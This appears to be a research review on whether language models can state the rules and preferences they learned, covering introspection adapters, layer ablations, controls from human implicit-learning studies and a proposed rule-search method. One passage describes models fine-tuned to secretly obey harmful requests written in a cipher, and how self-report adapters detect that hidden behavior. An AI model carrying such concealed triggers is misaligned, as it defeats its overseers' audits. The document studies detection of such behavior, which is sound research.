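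Even the results for random weights don't show how the models produced their reports. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training on the choices may have created, as a side effect, a separate tendency to name matching weights. The reports would then be accurate without depending on the process that makes the choices. A researcher has to look inside the model to find out whether the reports depend on that process.

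### Accurate reports that appear late

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the design with open-weight models, whose internal workings they could examine. Their main model was Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights and 64 layers. They trained it only on choices, again for 100 characters, and tested it as training went on:

| Correlation | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the choices and intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
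| Reported weights and weights behind the choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000 the model had learned most of the preferences but could barely report them. By step 3,000 its choices were somewhat better and its reports were far better, although none of its training examples contained a report. On the same rough conversion as before, the consistency of its reports rose from 58% to 81%. A researcher who had stopped at step 1,000 would have concluded that the model could choose by a rule but not state it.

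Atkinson and colleagues never trained the model to report, but they did select for good reports, so the result was not entirely spontaneous. They tried 15 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best average of choice and report accuracy after 2,000 steps. With their initial settings, the 32B model only began to recover the moderate accuracy it had before training.

Smaller Qwen3 models showed no such recovery, although they learned the choices about equally well. In the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, the correlation between reports and choices became negative. The researchers do not know why. In Gemma-4, a family of Google models, reports correlated strongly with choices only at the larger of two sizes, 31 billion weights, and only in some runs. In those runs, the reports improved along with the choices, without a delay.

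The failure at step 1,000 also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. Atkinson and colleagues had turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode in training and in the main tests. When they turned it on only for testing, the model's reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, without the early collapse. Although this was a single run, it suggests that at step 1,000 the model had usable information about its preferences but did not draw on it when it answered immediately.

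### Where the model stores its preferences

A language model processes its input through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Atkinson and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to each layer and left the original weights unchanged. Everything the model learned about the characters was in the adapter, which they could remove one layer at a time.

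The researchers removed the adapter from the first layer, then from the first two, and so on, and recorded how well the choices and reports still matched the intended weights. They then did the same starting from the last layer. In the model from step 3,000, the match worsened five or six layers earlier than in the model from step 1,000. The information about preferences had apparently moved toward the input during training.

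This move would explain the improvement if the researchers are right to suspect that a model can put a preference into words only when it stores the preference in an early enough layer. A preference that first appears in a late layer could still affect the choice between "A" and "B". They do not explain why the information moved.

The layer-freezing result fits this account, since the 14-billion-weight Qwen3's reports were more accurate when only its early layers were trained. A simpler possible explanation is that training fewer weights helps wherever they are. Atkinson and colleagues tested this by training only the later layers. With the first 20 or more layers frozen, the correlation between reports and choices was about zero, and with 5, 10 or 15 frozen it was negative. The position of the trained layers evidently mattered more than their number.

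The remaining experiment tests whether choices and reports use the same parts of the network. The researchers took the models from steps 1,000 and 3,000 and taught each of them one new character with a second, very small adapter. They did this for many characters and kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on step 3,000 reported accurately. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each part of the small adapter contributes to choosing and to reporting, which gave two lists of scores for each model.

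The two lists had an average similarity of 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. The accurate models relied most on layer 38 for both reporting and choosing. The inaccurate models relied most on layer 38 for reporting but on layer 49 for choosing, as the hypothesis about early storage would predict.

Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them with an intervention. They ranked the parts of each small adapter by importance for one task, switched off all but the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to preserve the same share of the effect.

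These experiments are good evidence that accurate reports use some of the same internal mechanisms as the choices they describe. They do not yet provide a test for a single model, because the two groups' similarity scores overlap. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 characters within the model from step 1,000, similarity correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.20). The paired models also differ in more than where they store preferences, since one group is built on a model with three times as much training. A rule with five weights is also simpler than Ryd's table lookup, where the model would have to report a sequence of steps.

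### Training models to report on themselves

Plunkett and colleagues trained each model to report its own preferences. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter that works on many models. They first fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one language model, each with a known behavior. For example, one copy always chose the cheapest home, and another added errors when a user asked it to fix spelling. They then trained the shared adapter so that each copy would describe its own behavior when asked a general question.

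An advantage of this design over training each model separately is that every copy uses the same reporting adapter. If two copies give different and correct reports about behaviors absent from the adapter's training, the adapter can supply the habit of reporting, but the difference between the reports must come from the copies themselves.

On behaviors held out from the adapter's training, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. Very small adapters also worked, and one that changed a single layer in the simplest possible way achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the models already had most of the information and that a small change was enough for them to express it. Single-layer adapters worked best before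 or around the middle of the network and worse in later layers, which agrees with Atkinson and colleagues' finding on the position of preferences.

The adapter often reports behaviors a model does not have, usually ones from its own training set. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested it on eight fine-tuned models and measured how many of 100 questions drew at least one correct report in five attempts. The count ranged from 0 to 100 across the models. For two models with almost no correct reports, nearly every answer described a behavior the model did not have.

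Kutsyk and Zieliński instead built a separate reporting adapter for each model from the model's own fine-tuning data. These adapters averaged 66% on the same measure, against 39% for the shared adapter. An adapter built from the training data might just describe that data, so they tested this possibility on successive versions of a model that was learning, from the same data throughout, to answer in French whenever a rare string appeared in the prompt. At most 8% of questions got a correct report when the model had barely learned the behavior, and more than half did once it had mostly learned it. The reports therefore depended on what the model had learned as well as on the data.

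For a classifier, however, these scores leave out the most important part, the rule. In the French example, the behavior is "answer in French" and the rule is "if the rare string is present". Kutsyk and Zieliński counted a report as correct if it mentioned the switch to French, whether or not it mentioned the string. By that standard, a classifier would only have to report that it sometimes answers "True". Shenoy and colleagues found the same limit with models that had learned to obey harmful requests written in a cipher. Their adapter detected the obedience in seven of nine models but never mentioned a cipher. They point out that the ciphers' names appeared only in the users' messages, and that fine-tuning trained the models to produce only the replies.

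If that explanation is right, it matters for classification in general, because a classification rule is a condition on the input. Models may be able to report habits in their output more easily than conditions on their input. They can still report some conditions, though. The reports that Shenoy and colleagues trained for included a few, such as the one about fixing spelling, and the GPT-3.5 models in *Connecting the Dots* could sometimes define "named" functions, which are also rules about inputs.

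Training a model to report its rules can also fail outright. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. After training, it left out all five in about 90% of dishes, up from 4%. When Agarwal asked which ingredients it would avoid, it named an average of 0.48 of the five before training and at most 0.16 afterward. Adding 20 examples that listed the banned ingredients to about 900 training recipes did not help.

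This failure may be specific to this training, which discouraged the model from writing the words "garlic" and "butter", words it needs to state the rule. The model also named banned ingredients less often when Agarwal asked what a professional chef would use. Before training, 93% of its answers to that question included one, compared with 36% after one training method and 14% after another. Agarwal argues that the model still had access to the rule, because its answers about what it would use in a dish predicted its later recipes for 88% of ingredients. But the 88% comes from a model that left garlic out of only 19% of dishes, so it cannot be one of the models that had learned to avoid all five banned ingredients.

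### What "cannot" means

When researchers write that a model cannot state its rule, they may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not state the rule when asked | Wrong answers to several fair questions, with and without written reasoning | A correct answer that the untrained model would rarely guess |
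| The model does not state the rule even after training to report | Failure on this rule after training that works for other held-out rules | A correct answer, with this rule left out of the reporting examples |
| No model of any size could state the rule | No finite set of experiments is enough | One model that follows the rule and states it |

Most of the negative results show only that a model failed to report a rule when asked under particular conditions. At step 1,000, Qwen3-32B reported its preferences badly when it had to answer immediately, but it did much better with reasoning turned on. After further training, it could also report them immediately. The claim that the model at step 1,000 "cannot" report its preferences is therefore incomplete without the conditions under which it failed.

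If a model fails to state its rule even after being trained to report rules, that is stronger evidence that it can't, but how strong depends on the training. GPT-3 was trained on statements of only nine kinds of rule, and Agarwal's 20 examples all had the same answer. Shenoy and colleagues used hundreds of models with different behaviors. Their adapter's accuracy on held-out behaviors rose from 20.5% when the training covered one category of behavior to 64.4% when it covered seven. A model that fails after narrow training might therefore succeed after more varied training. Success is weak evidence if the model's own rule was among the reporting examples, because the model could be repeating it.

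Nobody has good evidence that models of every size would be unable to state a rule that fits in a sentence, and so far larger models have tended to do better. They did so in the experiments by Atkinson and colleagues and by Shenoy and colleagues. Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 stated and used what it had learned better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, even though on three of those tasks it had not learned the training examples any better. None of these experiments used the strongest models of 2026, which may be able to report more. Size alone is not enough, since the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights reported their preferences worse after training than before it.

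Ryd found that two fairly small models did not state certain rules when asked. Ryd proposes training the chess model to explain its moves, with a judge that checks each explanation against the board, and then testing whether the model also gets better at reporting on other tasks. Until someone tries this, or something similar for the table lookup, it is unclear whether the two models lacked a description of the hidden step or had one that the questions did not bring out.

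## Ruling out false findings

A test for an articulation gap can show a gap that does not exist, for example because the model misunderstood the question. It can also make a model seem to know its own workings when it only guessed the rule or worked it out from examples. Psychologists ran into both problems when they studied whether people can learn rules unconsciously, and most of their checks work for language models too.

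### Reber's artificial grammar

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber asked people to memorize strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar. Such a grammar is a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the entrance to an exit and writing down each letter produces a grammatical string. In a version that later experiments used, MTTV and VXVRXVT are grammatical but MXVT is not, because X cannot directly follow M.

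The participants then judged whether new strings fit the grammar. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) reports that they judged 79% of 44 strings correctly, well above chance, yet could not state the rules. Reber concluded that they had learned the rules unconsciously.

However, the 79% that Reber's participants scored is below the 90% that Sherburn and colleagues suggest for a language model. By that standard, the participants did not follow the grammar, so we should not expect them to be able to state it. They must have used something else that gives the right answer about four times in five, and it would have been fair to ask them about that instead.

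In *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) investigated what people learn from studying grammatical strings. Fifty students studied such strings and then judged new ones. In each new string, they underlined the part that made it grammatical or crossed out the part that made it ungrammatical. Each student's marks amounted to a set of small rules, many of them only partly valid, that predicted the student's judgments with no significant remainder. The students could report what they were using, which was a collection of fragments.

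The marks don't show exactly what each student had in mind. *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (Perruchet and Pacteau, 1990) gives the example of someone who crosses out the T in MVRTR. That person may think that T is wrong in fourth place or next to last, or that the pair RT is not allowed. The same uncertainty remains when a language model names the word that decided a label.

Perruchet and Pacteau suspected that students judged strings mainly by the pairs of letters in them. They had some students study 20 whole strings and others study only the pairs that made up those strings. The second group never saw a whole string, so it could hardly have learned the grammar, but it judged new strings about as well as the first. In another experiment, students who had studied whole strings were much better at rejecting strings with a forbidden pair than strings with permitted pairs in the wrong places.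 The students also knew which pairs they had seen. On a recognition test, only 3 of the 25 old pairs seemed less familiar to them than any new pair.

One objection is that recognition may draw on unconscious knowledge, since a pair can feel familiar to someone who cannot say why. Shanks and St. John concede this possibility but reply that without recognition tests, researchers would have to rely on what people say unprompted, which is known to leave out things they are aware of.

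### Two criteria for a fair question

Shanks and St. John reviewed many experiments of this kind and proposed two criteria. The information criterion requires the question to target the information that actually produces the performance. The sensitivity criterion requires the question to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much as the performance test does.

In a 1987 experiment by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues, people pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen a target had appeared in. In each block of seven trials, the target's position on the seventh depended on its positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6. People got faster on the seventh trial over thousands of repetitions, but nobody could report the rule.

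To count as aware, a participant had to name all four earlier positions and the one that followed. But if the target was in quarter A on trial 6, it was twice as likely to be in A or D on trial 7 as in B or C. Someone who noticed only this could respond faster and still count as unaware, so the experiment fails the information criterion. It probably fails the sensitivity criterion too, because people answered the questions without the screen, keyboard and rhythm of the task to remind them.

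Even a sensitive question can miss what people know if they make little effort to answer it. *Implicit Learning* (Perruchet, 2008) describes a 1994 experiment in which people did no better than chance at recognizing sequences they had practiced. When other researchers repeated it in 1999 and paid for each correct answer, people recognized the sequences very well. The review found no set of conditions that reliably produced learning without awareness.

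Shanks and St. John accept that people often perform better than they can explain, but deny that this shows unconscious learning. Likewise, a language model that answers an open-ended question wrongly may still give the information when asked differently.

To meet the information criterion with a language model, a researcher should compare the rule the model states with both the model's own labels and the intended rule. To meet the sensitivity criterion, she should make the question that asks for the rule as similar as possible to the labeling task. If the model has 64 examples in its prompt when it labels, it should have the same 64 when it states the rule, and the same opportunity to reason first. She can also ask about parts of the rule, such as whether the position of a word matters.

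Shanks and St. John describe a 1991 experiment by Zoltan Dienes and colleagues that used questions of this kind. People saw the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and judged which letters could come next. Their answers revealed more knowledge than their free reports did, and the test was even more sensitive than the usual judgments of whole strings.

Partial questions can become too specific to test whether the model can state the rule. If the researcher asks whether "lamp river 4 song bird" would be True, the model can answer by labeling the string, without stating the rule. It is therefore best to report the answers to partial questions next to the answer to the open one.

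### Causes of a false gap

Some false gaps come from an unclear question. Perruchet notes that people leave out what they consider trivial and what they are unsure of, and Shanks and St. John suspect that people who are asked for rules may not mention fragments. A model may describe the topic of the strings because it takes "pattern" to mean a theme. The researcher can use several wordings and say that partial answers are welcome. She can also write the rule into the prompt and ask the original question again, word for word. If the model still doesn't state the rule, the question is at fault, or the model has trouble answering questions at all.

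Fine-tuning can cause that second problem, as it did for Ryd's chess models. To check for it, the researcher can put examples of a different, easy rule in the prompt and ask the model to state the rule, both before and after fine-tuning. If the model could state the easy rule before but not after, its failure to state the trained rule means little.

A grader that wrongly rejects correct statements becomes a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose a model follows 200 rules and states 190 of them correctly, and the grader rejects 5% of correct statements. The researcher will see about 20 gaps, about half of them grading errors. With a weak model that states only 10 of the 200 rules correctly, the same grader would produce fewer than one false gap on average. For a strong model, the researcher should read every rejected statement, or turn it into a program and compare the program's labels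 with the model's.

Another way to avoid relying on the grader is to have someone else use the statement. Shanks and St. John describe a 1989 experiment in which people learning to recognize grammatical strings explained to an imaginary partner how to do it. Other people then used these explanations and did worse than those who had trained. The explanations had left something out, but because they were unprompted, the trained people may have known more than they reported.

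Too few attempts can also create a false gap. If a model states each of 50 rules correctly half the time and the researcher asks four times about each, about three rules should get no correct answer by chance, since 50 × (½)⁴ ≈ 3. These three are no harder for the model than the rest. Psychologists have made this mistake by selecting the people or items that showed no awareness and finding that they still showed learning. Perruchet reports that a model with a single kind of memory can reproduce such results, as long as errors on the tests of awareness and learning are independent.

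Researchers can check an apparent gap by asking the model about the rule again and counting only the new answers. The GPT-3 experiment used 20 attempts per rule. Even if all 20 fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. The attempts should use different examples or wordings, because a model that always picks its most likely answer will give the same answer to the same prompt.

Finally, a partial rule may account for all of the model's labels, much as pairs of letters largely did for Reber's participants. Suppose the intended rule is "the five words are in alphabetical order", half the test strings follow it, and the rest are in a random wrong order. Five different words have 120 possible orders. The first three words are in order in 20 of them, and all five are in order in only one of those 20. A model that checks only whether the first three words are in order will mislabel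 19 of the 119 wrong orders, so its overall accuracy will be ½ + ½ × (100/119), or about 92%.

If this model's stated rule is that the first three words must be in alphabetical order, a grader who compares it with the intended rule will mark it wrong, and the researcher will report a gap even though the stated rule perfectly describes the model's own labels. Testing the model on strings with only the last two words out of order would reveal this. Any other rival rule that fits the training labels can be detected the same way, with strings on which it and the intended rule disagree.

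People can also rely on a side effect of a rule without noticing the rule. In a 1990 experiment that Perruchet describes, people worked with four-digit numbers that all contained one 3. Afterward they tended to choose numbers with a 3 as ones they had seen before, but could not report anything about the 3. Other researchers later showed that people made these choices partly by avoiding numbers with repeated digits.

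This works because a number with exactly one 3 has only three other digits that can repeat. If those digits are random, about 31% of such numbers contain a repeat, compared with 54% of numbers without a 3. Someone who chose the number without a repeated digit, and guessed when both numbers or neither had one, would pick the number with a 3 about 62% of the time. Asking this person about the 3 would violate the information criterion.

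### Artificial languages for gpt-4o and o3-mini

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) ran three experiments from this tradition on two OpenAI models, gpt-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. Each experiment ended with questions about what the model had learned.

In the first, the models read short stories with invented nouns, most of which formed their plural with "-ka" in one version and a minority in the other. The models then had to fill in the plurals of new nouns:

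| | "-ka" used, 5 of 9 nouns regular | "-ka" used, 3 of 9 nouns regular | Runs that named "-ka" as the regular ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% | 17 of 30 |
| Human adults | 65.0% | 51.7% | – |

gpt-4o used "-ka" less than half the time in one version and hardly ever in the other, so it was not following a rule that new nouns take "-ka". Its failure to name the ending is therefore not evidence that it held a rule it could not state.

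In the second experiment, each sentence had two phrases, and each phrase had a marker such as "alt" followed by a word from a longer list. Certain words went only with certain markers. After seeing 24 correct sentences, the models judged 96 new ones, half of them wrong. According to Ma and Xu, gpt-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences and none of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of about 80%. When they asked it to explain its judgments and correct some wrong sentences, it could tell markers from other words but never identified which words went with which markers.

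A model that ignored the pairings would have accepted wrong pairs as readily as right ones. Since gpt-4o accepted no wrong pairs, its labels seem to have depended on something its explanation left out. The simplest possibility is that it remembered the pairs it had seen. There were only 12 correct pairs of marker and word, and the 24 sentences contained 48 pairs, so each correct pair appeared about four times on average. The model could have rejected any unfamiliar pair without sorting the words into groups. Asking about particular pairs would have met the information criterion better than asking for the general pattern.

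In the same experiment, o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence, including the correct ones. In many runs, its stated rule was that a sentence had to match one of the examples exactly. It had failed to learn the language, but that rule fit its labels well, so it showed no articulation gap.

The third experiment used two grammars of Reber's type. The models judged 120 strings, were told after each one whether they were right, and then answered seven questions. Like people, both models judged strings from the easier grammar more accurately and answered the questions about it better.

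The questionnaire asks which letters tend to come first, second or last, which letter cannot appear twice in a row, and which letters tend to follow "X" or a pair such as "XT". These questions make sense if the models learned fragments, but they don't test whether a model can state the whole grammar. They also don't test whether it reports what it used, because Ma and Xu compared the answers with the grammar and not with the model's own judgments. All 120 strings were still in the conversation, so a model could have answered by counting letters when it was given the questions.

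Ma and Xu describe the questionnaire as a test of implicit knowledge, although direct questions usually test explicit knowledge. People chose from multiple-choice answers while the models had to write their own, so their scores are hard to compare. The experiments show similarities in how people and these models learn artificial languages but provide no clear case of an articulation gap.

### Correct statements from other sources

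A correct statement can also mislead, because the model may have guessed it, as Ryd's model did with addition. Anyone who sees a list of words with a few numbers among them might well guess "contains a digit".

The model may also have inferred the rule from labeled examples in its prompt. This is easy to overlook when the labels are derived from the model's internal states, because predicting them seems to require access to those states.

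*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two experiments of that kind. In the first, Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations while it read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They divided the sentences into two groups according to how strongly the activations pointed in a certain direction. In a new prompt, they gave the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label others. The model did much better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

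Singh and colleagues suspected that the groups also differed in ways anyone could see from the sentences, such as whether a sentence described something wrong. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. The probes received only the word embeddings, from before the model combines information across words, and predicted the group labels at least as well as Llama-3.1-8B did.

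Ji-An's team had found some of its directions by fitting a classifier to sentences labeled as right or wrong conduct. In another check, Singh and colleagues shuffled those labels before fitting the classifier, so the resulting direction had no particular meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have reached by always choosing the more common label.

The second experiment, by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerned conflicts between what a model knows and what its prompt contains. A model knows that the capital of France is Paris, for instance, but reads that it is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly each answer was represented inside the model, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from examples. Singh and colleagues trained probes that received only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome":

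| | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, strength of "Paris" | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, strength of "Rome" | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of "Paris" | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of "Rome" | 42% | 50% |

The probes had no information about the conflict itself. Singh and colleagues suggest that the probes relied on something simple, such as how common each name is.

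The probes had an advantage, since they could learn from up to 450 examples while the models had 30. They show that the answers were available from the input, which is enough to undermine the original argument, but not that the models found them there. The result with shuffled labels could also have arisen because an arbitrary direction is hard to learn from a few examples, even for a model that can monitor its activations. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the evidence for such monitoring is insufficient.

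They also tested whether models can detect tampering with their activations, as Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had reported for Claude models in 2025. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported tampering when the researchers added a concept to their activations. But both also reported it when the researchers changed only the prompt, by telling the model it was obsessed with the concept. The models may have been reacting to anything unusual. A report can therefore be correct for the wrong reason, even when the input alone doesn't reveal the answer.

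The input to a classification rule always contains the relevant information. A correct statement of the rule is therefore stronger evidence of self-knowledge when the model could not have guessed the rule or inferred it from its prompt.

### Controls for a correct statement

The easiest control is to ask the model the same question before training. If it names the rule in 30 of 100 attempts before training and in 35 afterward, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the model would have given most of the correct answers without training.

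But the untrained model is an imperfect comparison. *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* found that people with no training judged strings by irrelevant features, a bias that trained people did not show. People who trained on randomized strings had less of this bias. Similarly, fine-tuning on five-word strings may make a model more likely to talk about words and digits, whatever the labels are. A better comparison is a copy of the model fine-tuned on the same strings with shuffled labels, which leave it no rule to learn.

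Arbitrary rules make guessing less likely to succeed. If the researcher draws the key word in "contains the word W" at random from a thousand words, a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of naming it. The form of the rule may still be easy to guess, so the researcher should draw that at random as well. Plunkett and colleagues similarly used random weights. However, arbitrary rules may be harder for a model to learn and to put into words, which increases the risk of a false gap.

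Neither control prevents the model from working out the rule from the evidence when asked. To test for that, the researcher can give another model the same evidence and ask it for the rule. If the other model does as well as the classifier, the classifier's answer doesn't require self-knowledge. A worse result may only mean that the other model is weaker. Using an untrained copy of the classifier mostly avoids this problem, because the two models start with the same abilities.

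"The same evidence" also needs a careful definition. Singh and colleagues point out that an observer who sees enough of a model's choices can estimate the weights behind them, as Plunkett and colleagues did with logistic regression. The model therefore has an advantage only over an observer who sees just what is in its prompt. Singh and colleagues also describe a stricter standard, which Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed in 2025, under which a model's report must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

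A stronger version of the comparison uses two copies of one model, fine-tuned on different rules. One might learn "contains 'lizard' and a digit" and the other "contains 'lizard' and a single-character item". The researcher shows both copies the same examples, chosen to fit both rules, and asks each for its rule. If each copy's answer matches the rule it was trained on, the difference must come from their training, since their prompts are identical.

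Even then, the model's report of its rule may not come from observing the process that produces its labels. Singh and colleagues discuss a 2024 experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, in which fine-tuned models predicted their own behavior better than other models could. A model could do this by working out what it would answer and then describing that answer. A classifier would have to imagine some strings, label them and look for the pattern. This would give it an advantage over an outsider, but it would still be inferring its rule from its labels.

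### Checklist

| Finding | Control | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Write the rule in the prompt and ask for it in the same words | A question the model misunderstands |
| Gap | Ask for an easy rule before and after fine-tuning | Damage to the model's ability to answer |
| Gap | Read the rejected statements, or run them as programs | Grading errors |
| Gap | Ask again, with new examples and wordings | Bad luck in a few attempts |
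| Gap | Compare the statement with the model's own labels on separating inputs | A partial rule that the model reported correctly |
| Gap | Ask about parts of the rule, with the same examples and time to reason as for labeling | A question that is less sensitive than the labeling test |
| Correct statement | Ask the untrained model | A guess the model would have made anyway |
| Correct statement | Ask a copy trained on shuffled labels | A guess prompted by the training material |
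| Correct statement | Draw the rule at random | A guess based on common sense |
| Correct statement | Give the same evidence to a different model | A rule that anyone could infer from the prompt |
| Correct prediction of internal states | Train a probe on the input alone | An answer available from the input |

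## Searching a space of candidate rules

The checks for false gaps apply to one rule at a time, and someone has to choose that rule. Sherburn and colleagues wrote 29 templates, and Loo and colleagues took 112 rules from an experiment with people. If articulation gaps occur only with certain unusual rules, short lists like these could easily miss them. A program can generate thousands of candidate rules and test them all in the same way.

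The goal is to find a short, one-sentence rule that the classifier follows almost perfectly but fails to state after fair questioning.

Nobody seems to have published an automated search for such rules, although a small project could have gone unnoticed. Researchers have built most of the necessary parts for other purposes, and the procedure below combines them. Nobody appears to have tried this combination, so it is unknown how many rules it would find.

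### Why random labels will not do

The easiest way to produce many classification tasks is to label inputs at random. A classifier can learn such labels, but they usually have no short description.

Loo and colleagues' colored shapes come in 27 kinds. Each kind can be True or False, which allows 2²⁷ = 134,217,728 labelings. Suppose a statement may use up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which would have room for the nine features, "and", "or", "not" and a few others. The number of possible statements is

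20 + 20² + 20³ + 20⁴ + 20⁵ = 3,368,420.

Even if every one of these described a different labeling, they would cover only 2.5% of the total, so at least 97% of labelings have no statement that short. The real share without one is higher, because "blue or small" and "small or blue" describe the same labeling and "or or blue" describes none.

A model could still label the shapes perfectly under one of these labelings by memorizing the label for each of the 27 kinds. If it then failed to give a short rule, it would be because no short rule exists.

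With strings, the imbalance is far greater. A list of a thousand words gives 10¹⁵ five-word strings, which can be labeled in 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ ways. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives only about 2³¹² English sentences of up to 20 words. A search therefore has to start from statements and derive the labels from them.

Labels can also follow a rule that nobody first put into words. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) labeled sentences by which side of a chosen direction a model's activations fell on. Eight models learned these labels from examples, and they did much better when the activations varied widely along that direction. Such labels are useful for studying what models can learn, but nobody knows in advance whether a short sentence describes them, so a model's failure to state the rule would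 prove little.

### The search step by step

1. Define a grammar, meaning a list of simple conditions and the ways of combining them.
2. Remove rules that label every input alike, and keep only one of any set of rules that give identical labels.
3. For each remaining rule, generate labeled examples, half True and half False.
4. Have the classifier label 20 new inputs, and drop the rule if it makes a mistake.
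5. Ask for the rule ten times, but only for the rules that passed step 4.
6. Score the gap between the labels and the statements.
7. Repeat the labeling and the questions on fresh data for every rule that still shows a gap.

The colored shapes illustrate the first two steps. The nine features and their negations make 18 simple conditions. Joining any two of them with "and", "or" or "or, but not both" gives 459 combinations, for a total of 477 rules. However, 135 of the combinations use two conditions on the same attribute. These are either constant, like "blue and green", or equivalent to a simpler rule, like "blue or green", which means "not yellow". Each "but not both" rule across two attributes also appears twice, since negating both of its conditions changes nothing. Removing the 135 combinations and the 54 duplicates leaves 288 rules.

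A program can find duplicate rules by labeling all 27 kinds of shape under every rule and comparing the results. With strings, it has to use a large sample, which should include the out-of-distribution strings used in later tests. Otherwise it may merge two rules that differ only on those strings.

Balancing the examples takes care when True inputs are rare, as with the rule "the five words are in alphabetical order". The generator can sort one set of five words to make a True string and shuffle another set to make a False one. If both sets come from the same word list, the labels depend only on the order of the words.

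The examples should also rule out every other candidate rule. No fixed list of eight objects could do this for all 288 shape rules, because eight labels can form only 256 patterns. The program can check each set of examples against every other rule and draw a new set if another rule fits.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes a corpus of 12,000 rules for puzzles on colored grids, built in much this way. One program proposes grids and another labels them by the rule. A check then tests whether the six examples identify the rule. The colors change with every example, so no rule can depend on a particular color. No language model wrote or checked any of the rules. Generating the corpus took 55.9 hours on 14 ordinary processors, and an independent audit took another 26 hours on eight, so a large rule set does not require expensive hardware.

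The 20 inputs in step 4 should include some that the rule and its likely alternatives would label differently. The ten attempts in step 5 should use different examples and wordings. The researcher can ask the same questions about the same inputs with shuffled labels to measure how often the model would simply guess the rule, as it did with addition in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*.

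For step 6, the notation for agreement gives a simple score:

G = A(f, r; D) − A(f, s; D).

Here D is a balanced source of new inputs, r is the candidate rule and s is the best of the model's ten statements. The researcher should pick the best statement on one set of inputs and compute G on another, so that a chance fit does not count. If the model states its rule correctly, G is zero. If the model's labels match the rule on 99% of inputs and match the statement on 75%, G is 0.24.

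If the model follows a partial rule and reports it correctly, G is negative. For the model that checks only the first three of five words for alphabetical order, G would be about −0.08.

Researchers should read some of the raw replies before scoring them. *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) asked a Claude Sonnet model to propose rules for the meanings of invented words. On one hard word, the same model succeeded 30%, then 0%, then 90% of the time as the prompt and the program that read the replies were revised. The last version let the model reason before answering and gave it enough room to finish. An automated search using the second version would have recorded a total failure.

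### Errors across 500 rules

A search over many rules produces false findings even when each test is fairly reliable. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of inputs correctly under each of 500 rules, and a rule passes the screen if the classifier labels all 20 test inputs correctly. Each rule passes with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, so about 61 rules pass by luck. If the classifier cannot state these rules, they will look like cases of unstated knowledge, though it never properly learned them.

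Asking the classifier to state its rules also produces false gaps. Suppose it follows all 500 rules perfectly and states each one correctly on 30% of attempts. The probability that it fails to state a given rule ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, so about 14 rules will appear to be ones it cannot state, although it can state them as well as the others.

A second, larger test removes nearly all of these errors:

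| True state of the 500 rules | First test | Expected to pass | Second test | Expected to pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled with 90% accuracy | No errors in 20 | 61 | At most 4 errors in 200 | Less than 0.001 |
| Stated on 30% of attempts | No success in 10 | 14 | No success in 20 more | About 0.01 |

The second test allows a few errors because requiring all 200 labels to be correct would eliminate good classifiers too. A classifier with 99% accuracy passes the version in the table about 95% of the time.

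In practice, the 500 rules will be a mixture. Suppose the model applies 200 of them with 90% accuracy but never states them, follows another 290 perfectly and states them on 30% of attempts, and has real gaps on the last ten. The first round will find about 43 apparent gaps, and after the second, probably only the ten real ones will remain. The first round takes 10,000 labels and the second about 8,600, compared with 100,000 for giving all 500 rules the larger test.

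The final result should use only the figures from the second round, since luck helped some rules to pass the first.

Smaller defects are harder to remove. A classifier with 95% accuracy passes the first screen 36% of the time and the second about 3%. A model that states a rule on 5% of attempts has a 21% chance of failing on all 30 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 5%, the researcher needs 59 failures in a row. If she wants that confidence for 14 rules together, she needs about 110 failures in a row for each rule.

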